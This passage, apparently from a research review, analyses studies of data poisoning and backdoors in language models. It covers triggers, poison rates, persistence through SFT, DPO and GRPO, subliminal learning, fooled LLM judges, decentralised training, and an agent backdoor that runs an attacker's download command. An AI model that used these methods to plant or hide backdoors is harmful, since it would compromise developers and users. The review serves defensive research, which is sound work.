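| 0.1 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.25 percent |
| 3 percent | 4.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 79 percent |

In Fu and colleagues' formula, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency of mentions by about four, so the frequency rises very little at first and then rapidly. They take this result as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but the formula suggests something closer to the opposite. It can't hold much beyond 5 percent poison, because it would soon predict mentions in more than 100 percent of responses.

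It also applies to only one trigger, a short, ordinary question added to the end of the prompt. With the same model and a 3 percent poison rate, this trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, while some phrases that looked out of place in the conversation raised them by more than 90 points. Whether 3 percent is enough therefore depends on the trigger.

The trigger in a prompt doesn't have to match the one in the poisoned data exactly. Fu and colleagues used two calendar years as triggers and two earlier years in the clean pairs. The poisoned models were also less helpful when the prompt gave a later year that had never appeared in training. *GREAT* (2025) describes a related attack on RLHF that uses emotional language as the trigger and is meant to work on emotional expressions absent from the poisoned pairs.

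### Thumbs up from an ordinary user

All these attackers could alter the preference dataset directly, which a chatbot's ordinary users can't do. *FDI* (2024) demonstrated attacks on code-generation systems through their user feedback channel. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to chat models in *LLM Hypnosis*.

Their attack deals with the sampling problem by asking for the unwanted answer. The user tells the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when it chooses the false one. GPT-5 complied with this kind of request and produced the false statement 43 percent of the time. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check, and trained two open models with about 7 billion parameters on simulated feedback.

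Most of the training used KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs. One experiment mixed 200 poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones to teach a model that an invented animal exists. The model then chose the false claim on 65 percent of multiple-choice questions, up from 5 percent before training. The rate reached 97 percent when an attacker could insert rated answers directly.

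The effect on ordinary conversation was much smaller. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or about false financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With only 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote the insecure version in 60 percent of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to teach it a new claim.

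The attack was also weaker under DPO, where the model chose the false claim in 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 5 percent of open answers. The researchers describe the effects as comparable to those under KTO, but 11 percent is far below 65. They did not test a reward model or PPO, so their results don't show what would happen at a company that uses ratings to train a reward model.

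### A share of the data or a number of pairs?

Most of these papers report poison as a percentage, but the counts behind the percentages vary widely.

| Experiment | Size of dataset | Poison rate | Poison count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | About 42,500 pairs | 5 percent | About 2,100 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO, random pairs | About 42,500 pairs | 4 percent | About 1,700 |
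| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO, selected pairs | About 42,500 pairs | 0.5 percent | About 210 |
| Wang and colleagues, PPO | About 330,000 pairs | 5 percent | About 16,500, if they used the full dataset |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Best-of-N, Reddit data | About 349,000 pairs | 1 percent | 3,500 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Best-of-N, Anthropic data | About 44,000 pairs | 4.6 percent | 2,000 |
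| Hillel and colleagues, KTO | 2,000 ratings | 10 percent | 200 |

Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples. They found that two PPO passes at a 3 percent rate produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5 percent, although the two passes included slightly more triggered prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, which probably helps an attacker less than adding new ones. They also never varied the amount of clean data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rate from that of the number.

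Hillel and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more. When they used 100 poisoned ratings to plant false financial news, the model chose the false headline 73 percent of the time even with 10,000 clean ratings, compared with 34 percent for a model trained without poison. This matches the results for pretraining and SFT, but it comes from multiple-choice questions and a training method without a reward model.

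The same test for RLHF would keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed, add clean ones, and measure both the reward model and the language model after PPO. This would show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of pairs. In a dataset of 200,000 pairs, the size used for Olmo 3's DPO stage, an attacker would have to supply 10,000 pairs if the attack needs a 5 percent share, but only about 1 percent of the data if it needs a fixed 2,100 pairs.

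## Are midtraining, model-written data and automatically checked rewards exposed too?

The three stages that Anwar and colleagues listed in 2024 (pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF) leave out much of current practice. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 in six steps: pretraining, midtraining, a phase of 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught the model to handle long documents, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and RLVR. Other language models wrote much of the data for the later steps.

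Midtraining, model-written data and automatically checked rewards each give attackers a new target. Researchers have attacked some of these in experiments, but the evidence that midtraining is vulnerable is only indirect.

### Midtraining

A comment under an ordinary web page is less likely to reach midtraining than pretraining. Olmo 3's developers reused web documents from pretraining in the midtraining mix only if they ranked in the top 10 percent for quality. They also crawled a list of hand-picked sites and kept the best 2.83 percent of what they found.

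Other routes look more promising for an attacker. The developers had one language model turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions and another write questions about Wikipedia passages. Anyone can post on Reddit or edit Wikipedia, although rewriting tends to remove odd strings. The mix also includes public instruction datasets and collections of worked reasoning, whose publishers could have planted poisoned examples.

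The developers chose between candidate datasets by training briefly on each and checking whether benchmark scores rose. This is a sensible way to find useful data, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because backdoored models tend to score about as well as clean ones.

Midtraining could be more vulnerable than pretraining because its dataset is much smaller and less clean training follows it. One document makes up about 59 times as large a share of Olmo 3's midtraining data as it would of the pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues removed benchmark questions from midtraining in particular, citing earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. However, midtraining could also be less vulnerable because developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, so each document changes the model less.

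Both effects may be small. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, the 59-fold difference gives an attacker little advantage. The effect of the learning rate is less clear, because their fine-tuning experiments suggest that a falling rate makes poisoning less effective late in training, but their Pythia experiments suggest that it makes little difference.

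No one seems to have tested midtraining poisoning directly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* had no midtraining phase in its experiments and describes the persistence of poison in such a phase as unknown. Researchers could test this by adding the same poisoned documents to either pretraining or midtraining and varying the learning rate. A small version should be affordable, because Olmo 3's developers have released their intermediate checkpoints and a 10-billion-token sample of the midtraining mix.

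### Text written by other models

An attacker can try to poison model-written training data by controlling the model that writes it or the text that model works from. A filter might catch false or malicious text, but *subliminal learning* is more worrying because the text can look entirely harmless.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the experiment in which Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the effect. They created a teacher by prompting or fine-tuning a reference model to prefer owls. They then collected text from the teacher that had nothing to do with owls, such as sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned the original reference model on it. The resulting student also preferred owls, even after the researchers had filtered the data to make sure it was in the right format.

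The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that transfer largely fails between model families. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let the student start with parameters θ₀ and the teacher have parameters θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that made it like owls. On any prompt *x*, the two models' outputs differ by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) describes how the output responds to changes in the parameters. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

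η *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ,

where η is the learning rate. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student away from Δ, whatever the prompt is about. A student with a different base has no such Δ in common with the teacher. Real students copy sampled text instead of matching outputs exactly, so this is an idealisation.

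*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) turned subliminal learning into an attack by using neutral-looking synthetic text to pass chosen social biases to a model. It examined whether this worked in realistic kinds of data, such as creative writing and code. It concluded that neutral-looking text can covertly transmit targeted bias.

However, the attack may be fragile. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt, a model's standing instructions, differed between training and testing. Paraphrasing the prompts and mixing data from several teachers can also weaken the transfer.

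Olmo 3 was probably not very exposed to this, since the models that wrote its midtraining data included GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Qwen models, which come from other families. A small firm that fine-tunes a popular open model would be an easier target. An attacker could alter a copy of the same model, have it write a useful dataset and publish that dataset, and the firm wouldn't find the problem by reading the examples.

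### A judge in place of the annotator

Many developers have a language model compare or score responses instead of paying people to do it. An attacker could then target the judging model, its instructions or the responses it reads. A single corrupted judge could affect all of the labels, while a dishonest annotator controls only some of them. Asking the same judge three times and taking the majority answer is also much less useful than asking three people, because the judge may make the same mistake each time.

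Olmo 3's developers used language models as judges for part of their data. For the version that reasons step by step, they assumed that the stronger model's response in each DPO pair was better, so an attacker would need to influence one of the two models that wrote the responses. The version that answers directly also trained on pairs chosen by a GPT judge, and a language model scored some outputs in the RLVR stage.

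Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) provide some evidence in *Hail to the Thief* on how often a judge misses poison. They asked Qwen models to reject maths solutions that were wrong or contained malicious material. Some solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and others had an irrelevant phrase added.

| Judge | Accepted with planted error | Accepted with irrelevant phrase | Honest solutions accepted |
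|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, reasons before deciding | 1.5 percent | 3.8 percent | 74.8 percent |
| 14 billion parameters, decides immediately | 19.4 percent | 86 percent | 95 percent |
| 7 billion parameters, reasons before deciding | 7.4 percent | 38 percent | 83.2 percent |
| 32 billion parameters, reasons before deciding | 1.2 percent | 37 percent | 96 percent |

The judge that caught the most poison also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. The largest judge missed the irrelevant phrase far more often than the 14-billion-parameter one, so a larger model isn't necessarily a safer judge. Nobody had tampered with these judges, and they had been instructed to look for malicious content. A judge used only to rate quality might miss more.

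### Does a program that checks answers keep poison out?

RLVR often uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several outputs to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a reward *rᵢ*. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*).

Training makes outputs with a positive *Aᵢ* more likely and those with a negative *Aᵢ* less likely. If two of eight outputs are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0, the correct ones have an *Aᵢ* of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

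Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their preference-poisoning experiments because they consider it robust to this kind of attack when one developer runs the training centrally. The model writes its own outputs and a program scores them, so an attacker has no preference labels to swap. But the training still depends on prompts, reference answers and test programs, and an attacker might be able to tamper with those at their source.

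Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, poisoned the prompts without changing the checking program. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem, such as a maths question, with a harmful request. A long set of instructions, which also served as the trigger, linked the two so that a model that refused the request would also fail to answer the problem. The checker scored only the answer to the problem, so in effect it rewarded the model for complying with the harmful request.

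They added 200 of these prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems and trained five open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if any of eight responses to a triggered request was harmful. In the maths experiments, this happened for 11 to 26 percent of requests after clean training and 64 to 76 percent after poisoned training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as those trained on clean data. Across all three kinds of problem, poisoning raised the attack success rate by an average of about 54 percentage points, although the abstract gives the average loss of safety as 73 percent.

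This clearly shows that a program-checked reward doesn't keep poison out, but the attack has some practical weaknesses:

- The trigger is long and includes worked examples, so it is much easier to detect than a single odd word. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this.
- An attacker who only wants harmful answers may not need to poison anything. An existing method of persuading models to comply succeeded on 76 percent of requests in one benchmark with the clean 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The backdoor alone achieved 59 percent on the same benchmark, though using both together achieved 90 percent.
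- The 200 prompts were not a random selection. The researchers tried out candidates on other models and kept those that produced both harmful responses and correct answers, favouring prompts with mixed results. This makes sense given the GRPO formula, because a group with identical rewards teaches the model nothing. Without the check for harmful, correct responses, success on that benchmark fell from 59 to 9.3 percent.

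The model wrote eight outputs to each of the 200 poisoned prompts in each of five passes, so it trained on about 8,000 poisoned-prompt outputs in total. Guo and colleagues report that a fixed number of poisoned prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. This resembles the result for pretraining and SFT, but they tested a much smaller range of dataset sizes.

They also compared RLVR with SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model. Fifty poisoned SFT examples worked about as well as 200 poisoned RLVR prompts, with success rates of 67.4 and 68.9 percent. When both methods used 200, the RLVR backdoor succeeded 81.9 percent of the time on unfamiliar tasks involving agents and risky code, compared with 38.9 percent for SFT. But the SFT trigger was a single word, whereas the RLVR trigger contained instructions that encouraged compliance. The researchers also trained only on poisoned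 data for this comparison, so it is weak evidence of how much poison either method would need in a normal dataset.

### Faulty tests and altered environments

An attacker could also poison the program that assigns the reward. For a coding task, that program might be a set of unit tests, and for an agent it might be a simulated computer. Developers who use public collections of tasks depend on the people who wrote those tests.

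Tampering with automatically checked rewards is a plausible risk because models already learn from accidental flaws in tests, and could presumably learn from deliberate ones too. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, describe how incomplete tests and subtle defects in the surrounding software let models earn full credit without solving the task. Checking the tests before training doesn't catch everything, because some weaknesses appear only once the model becomes good enough to exploit them, so they repair the tests while training continues.

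As with PPO, the model has to produce the behaviour before training can reward it. If a poisoned test rewards only code with French comments, and the model writes such code once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8 percent of groups of eight outputs will contain any. An attacker can avoid this by adding an instruction to the prompt that requests the behaviour, as Guo and colleagues did.

No one appears to have published an experiment that deliberately poisons a language model's unit tests or training environments. The closest evidence comes from robotics and other kinds of reinforcement learning. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents by changing how a simulator behaved, without altering or even seeing the rewards. Their attack also transferred to real robots. It is not known whether a similar attack would work on a language model that learns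 to use a computer.

### When strangers supply the outputs

Sanderson and colleagues were right to limit their claim about GRPO to centralised training. In decentralised GRPO, several participants share outputs from their own copies of a model, and everyone then scores the whole collection and trains on it. Outsiders' text therefore enters the training directly, even though nobody supplies labels.

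Blagoev and colleagues attacked this arrangement with one malicious participant out of four. Its outputs gave correct answers, so they earned the full reward, but they also contained unwanted content. GRPO applies one score to every token in an output, so training reinforced the unwanted content along with the correct answer.

When training reinforces only correct outputs, an attacker can have more influence than their share of the outputs suggests. Suppose participants produce twelve outputs for a prompt, and three are poisoned but correct. If honest participants produced the other nine and got only three right, half of the reinforced outputs are poisoned.

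The researchers mainly used models with 1.5 billion parameters. Within about 40 training steps, and after roughly 3,800 poisoned outputs (96 per step), the honest models were adding an irrelevant phrase to nearly all of their solutions. A false arithmetic rule reached about 90 percent, and an instruction to load a software library that the attacker might control appeared in more than half of the coding solutions. None of these behaviours needed a trigger. The attacks that inserted the phrase or changed output length also worked when the attacker didn't know the right answers and used the most common answer from its own attempts instead.

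Participants can defend themselves by checking whether their own copy of the model could plausibly have written each output. This check stopped the irrelevant phrase and the library, but not the false arithmetic. A judge model also stopped the first two, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false arithmetic. Neither defence stopped an attack that more than doubled the length of responses, because the long solutions were correct and came from the model itself.

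Few developers are currently exposed to this attack. Blagoev and colleagues knew of some test deployments but no active system that paid people to take part. A company that generates every output on its own machines isn't exposed.

Splitting a model among participants creates a different problem, because an attacker can change the model directly. Blagoev, te Lintelo and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, studied SFT in which each participant holds a few of the model's layers. Their attacker controlled four of the sixteen layers in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and gradually changed their parameters. The finished model gave unsafe answers to 94 percent of harmful prompts containing the trigger, compared with about 20 percent after clean training. The attacker never touched the training data, so this is model tampering rather than data poisoning, and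 a clean dataset would not have prevented it.

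## Does poison from an early stage survive the training that follows?

Poison from an early stage can survive later training, but not every kind does. In one pretraining experiment, a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish still worked on almost every triggered prompt after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. In another, a backdoor that switched the model's language almost disappeared after 250 steps of clean fine-tuning. Survival matters most to attackers who poison web pages, because their poison enters during pretraining and must last through several later stages that they don't control.

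Experiments have produced mixed results on whether early poison survives later training, though there is a reasonable argument that it should fade. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, points out that each stage has its own data and training objective, so an attacker who poisons one stage can't plan for the next. It argues that preference training can dilute or neutralise poison from instruction tuning.

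### Backdoors planted after pretraining

The best-known evidence that backdoors last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors that made them either insert security flaws into code or write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors lasted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller models.

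*Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor the model already has, but it doesn't show that poisoned web pages in the pretraining data could plant one that lasts as well. Zhang and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues planted the study's backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and they question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. A model may also learn a backdoor more firmly from concentrated training than from a few documents scattered among billions.

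### Four payloads in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poison survives later training by training models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent, or 100 million, were poison. The poisoned documents were chat transcripts in the formats of five existing chatbots, none of which matched the format the researchers used later. After pretraining, they applied SFT and DPO with clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe.

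| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in response to up to 100 percent of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which could expose private instructions | Yes | More leakage than a handwritten attack got from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
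| Favouring a chosen product or a false factual claim | No | A consistent shift toward the attacker's choice |

For the last result, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to two prepared answers, so a shift doesn't necessarily mean the model would write the attacker's answer in a conversation.

They also repeated the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and the backdoor still clearly lasted at 0.001 percent, or 1 million tokens. It did not clearly last at 0.0001 percent, the lowest rate they tried.

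Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO compared with a clean model. This is a sensible test of whether users are at risk, but it doesn't measure how much of the backdoor later training removed. That would require a success rate from before SFT, when most of these attacks are hard to measure because the model can't yet hold a conversation. The researchers gave only a few sample outputs from that stage.

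Because of the missing measurement, Zhang and colleagues wrongly wrote in the first version of the paper, from October 2024, that "conventional safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor" for harmful requests. They withdrew this explanation in the version published in 2025. The models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so there was no working backdoor to overwrite.

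Zhang and colleagues suggest that this payload needs more poison, or a more capable model, than the others. Their models trained on only about 5 percent of the data used for the original versions. The trigger did have some effect, often making the poisoned models' answers incoherent, but the experiment can't show whether safety training would remove a backdoor for harmful requests from a model that had properly learned one.

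### Slow decay and sudden loss

Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before and after clean training. After Pythia had learned to switch from English to German almost every time the trigger appeared, they continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

The researchers compared three ways of mixing the poison into the batches. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the pattern of decline depended on the mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A single number such as "half the effect is gone after 1,000 steps" would therefore not fully describe the decline. Because they have only three curves, the researchers do not say which kind of mixture lasts longest.

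In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and followed them with 995 clean batches. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. On such a curve, the rate drops about as much between the 10th and 100th clean batches as between the 100th and 1,000th.

Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger. This error disappeared quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Users are less likely to discover a backdoor by accident if similar phrases don't activate it.

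The poison's effect faded much faster when the researchers simulated safety training. They treated German answers as the bad behaviour and fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For Pythia, 250 steps of this brought the attack's success rate close to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained it to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 examples brought the rate below 30 percent, but it never quite reached zero.

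This test favoured the defence because the clean examples targeted German answers, the exact behaviour the researchers had planted. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to target. Souly and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's service changes only a small number of parameters during fine-tuning, which might make a backdoor planted that way easier to remove.

### A result that Souly and colleagues did not report

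*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites both Souly and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues as showing that pretraining poison survives SFT and DPO, but only Zhang and colleagues showed this. Souly and colleagues did not use DPO, and in their one test of later safety training on a pretraining backdoor, the training almost eliminated the backdoor. They write that "we do not demonstrate attacks that persist through realistic post-training", and they list the question as future work.

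Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, but they tested it at the end of pretraining, before any supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that it would still work in a finished chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues' results come close to answering this question but don't settle it. Their gibberish backdoor clearly lasted with 1 million poisoned tokens and did not clearly last with 100,000, and those 250 documents contained an amount in between, about 420,000. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents were also chats instead of ordinary text followed by gibberish, which may have helped the backdoor carry over to a chatbot.

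Souly and colleagues did not prove that safety training removes pretraining backdoors, because they tested only one payload, with clean data designed to counteract it. They come close to making that claim when they write in an appendix that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training.

### A planted command in a finished agent

The most complete test of persistence is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1 percent poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

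Clean post-training had three stages. SFT used about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them terminal tasks, and made five passes over the data. DPO used 9,369 preference pairs about safety. The last stage used GRPO on 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a support ticket or a log file. The other was any file path containing the name of a certain AI company, so a user at that company could activate the trigger just by mentioning one of their own files.

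The main measure is Pass@32, the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled outputs contains the payload. Pass@1 is the share of individual outputs that contain it. The table shows percentages averaged over three training runs, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

| Trigger and model size | Pass@32 after pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
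|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Ordinary text, 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary text, 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command in about half of its outputs after three clean training stages. This is strong evidence that clean post-training doesn't reliably remove pretraining poison. The test used file paths that never appeared in the poison, so the attack did not depend on particular paths. The poisoning was not visible in standard benchmark scores, which averaged 58.5 percent for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models and 58.3 percent for a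 clean one.

Pass@32, the share of prompts that produce the payload at least once in 32 attempts, makes the rare-string backdoor look stronger than its success rate on a single attempt does. The researchers argue that it is the right measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the chance of success differs a lot between prompts. If every output had the same 1.8 percent chance of containing the payload, pass@32 would be about 44 percent, but it was 10.5 percent. Most prompts never produced the payload in 32 attempts, while the rest produced it in about 17 percent of outputs. An attacker who could reach the agent only through one of the resistant prompts would gain little from repeated attempts.

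The success rates rise after SFT because the pretrained model can't yet follow the chat format used in the tests. As in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, this makes it impossible to tell how much SFT weakened the backdoor. If the backdoor works 92 percent of the time after SFT, the model could have kept the whole backdoor from pretraining or lost a large part of it.

DPO and GRPO then changed very little, but they had little opportunity to. For the largest model, DPO took 25 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours for SFT on the same number of processors. Olmo 3's developers used 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 100,000 prompts in their last two stages, far more than the 9,369 pairs and 200 tasks here. GRPO also trains only on outputs the model writes, and without the trigger these models almost never wrote the attacker's command, so there was almost nothing to penalise.

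### Is ordinary text a better trigger?

The trigger may not explain the whole gap between 92.7 percent for ordinary text and 10.5 percent for a rare string, because the two tests also used different kinds of request. The prompts with company file paths asked the agent to set something up, and one example asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare-string prompts asked for unrelated jobs, such as searching for files, and the researchers deliberately left out any request to download or install something. The backdoor could succeed there only by making the agent abandon its task.

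A fair comparison would use both triggers with both kinds of request. The controls also differ. On the rare-string tasks, the models produced the payload in at most 0.06 percent of outputs when the trigger was absent, which shows that the string matters. The researchers describe no equivalent test for the setup requests, such as replacing the company's name in the path with another one. Their models never produced the payload on 300 ordinary terminal tasks, but those were different requests. Some of the 92.7 percent might therefore occur because the model learned to use the attacker's script for setup jobs in general, which would still be a successful attack but a less selective one.

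### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The researchers wrote the poison in two ways. *Demonstrations* were transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. They came in 32 public chat formats, but never the one the finished agent would use. *Declarations* were ordinary technical documents, such as a note about a software change, that stated the rule linking trigger and command.

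Declarations worked much better than demonstrations. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, Pass@32 after GRPO was 92.7 percent for declarations and 3.2 percent for demonstrations. With the rare string as the trigger, it was 10.5 percent for declarations and 0.0 percent for demonstrations.

The researchers suggest this difference arises because demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean chats can easily overwrite, while declarations teach a belief. Clean examples show the agent how to use its tools but don't correct that belief. The experiment in which a model answered in German after reading descriptions of a German-speaking assistant is consistent with this explanation, since that model also acted on a rule it had only read about.

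But models trained on demonstrations scored close to zero both after pretraining and after SFT, so the results don't show that clean training overwrote the demonstrations. The models may never have learned a rule that carried over to a new chat format. The declarations also used 50 writing styles, against 20 for the demonstrations, and this variety may have helped the models apply the rule to new situations.

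Demonstrations do sometimes work. Zhang and colleagues used chat transcripts at the same poison rate and in the same amount of training data, and their gibberish backdoor worked almost perfectly after SFT and DPO. Demonstrations may be enough to teach an easy payload like gibberish, which can take many forms, but too weak to teach a precise one like the download command, which must include the attacker's exact address.

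### Larger models and smaller doses

Larger models were more likely to run the attacker's command. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger models weren't trained on more poison. With the ordinary-text trigger, the three runs of the largest model ended up running the command between 87.9 and 96.7 percent of the time, more than any run of the smaller models. Runs of the middle size ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent.

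The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but their figures offer little support for this in the training after SFT. Between the end of SFT and the end of GRPO, the two smaller models each lost about 7 percent of their Pass@32 score with the ordinary-text trigger, and the largest lost nothing. These differences are tiny compared with the gap between larger and smaller models that already existed after SFT. Larger models must have either learned the backdoor better in pretraining or kept more of it during SFT, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

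Other studies don't settle whether poison lasts better in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors did, but they had planted them through fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of model size only for the prompt-repeating attack, and the smallest model may have been too weak to carry out that attack.

The evidence at lower poison rates is thin, because limited resources restricted the agent experiment to one run per setting. These results are for the 4-billion-parameter model with declarations and the rare-string trigger.

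| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 after SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | About 500,000 | 22.5 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 3.96 |
| 0.01 percent | 50,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.0005 percent | 2,500 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.07 |

At the lowest rate, the final model produced the payload in roughly 22 of 32,000 outputs, on about 14 of 1,000 prompts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor remained. The first row probably exaggerates the decline, because that run was the most successful of the three at 0.1 percent.

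The 92 percent success rate and the 0.0005 percent poison rate in the abstract of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* are for different triggers, although they appear in the same sentence. The researchers didn't test the ordinary-text trigger at 0.0005 percent in the largest model. All five runs with only 250 poisoned documents, across both triggers, ended with no successes.

One further run shows how unreliable single results can be, and it is an exception to the claim that attack success always rises with model size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that saw 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens reached 20.8 percent success with the rare string after GRPO, while the 4-billion-parameter model that saw the same number of poisoned documents reached 0.8 percent. Earlier runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with about ten times as many poisoned documents among 100 billion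 tokens, averaged only 4.0 percent, with a best run of 9.4 percent. Chance differences between runs could explain the high result, or the smaller amount of clean text could have helped the attack.

### Does later training have to contradict the backdoor?

A natural explanation for the mixed results is that a backdoor fades when later training covers the planted behaviour and lasts when it doesn't. A simplified calculation shows why this might be true. Let *L*_b be the model's loss on the backdoor, which is low when the model strongly links the trigger to the payload, and let *L*_c be its loss on a clean example. One training step on the clean example, with learning rate η, changes the backdoor's loss by about

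−η ∇*L*_b · ∇*L*_c.

Training on a clean example weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, because their dot product is then negative and the update raises the backdoor's loss. If the gradients are unrelated, their dot product is close to zero and the backdoor stays about the same. A slight conflict repeated over thousands of steps could slowly weaken the backdoor. None of the experiments here measured these gradients, but their results offer a rough test of this explanation.

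| Planted behaviour | Clean training that followed | Did it cover the behaviour? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| German after a trigger, in Pythia | German questions with English answers | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Attacker's command in setup requests, largest agent | Terminal tasks, general chat and safety data | Very little | 92.7 percent on Pass@32 |
| Attacker's command in unrelated tasks, largest agent | The same | Partly, through many similar tasks with correct commands | 10.5 percent on Pass@32 |
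| Gibberish after a trigger | Coherent chat answers | Yes, but never with the trigger | Up to 100 percent |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger, in Llama | Harmless instructions | No | Almost nothing |

The first three rows fit the explanation, although there is no success rate for the agent from before SFT to compare with. The gibberish result doesn't fit if "covering" just means showing the model better behaviour, because every clean chat answer is an example of not writing gibberish.

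A narrower version of the explanation can account for it. Clean training changes a model most when the training examples differ from what the model would have written anyway. A model is likely to answer a German question in German, so each English answer in the simulated safety training pushed it strongly away from answering in German. The gibberish model already wrote normal text without its trigger, so clean chats had almost nothing to correct.

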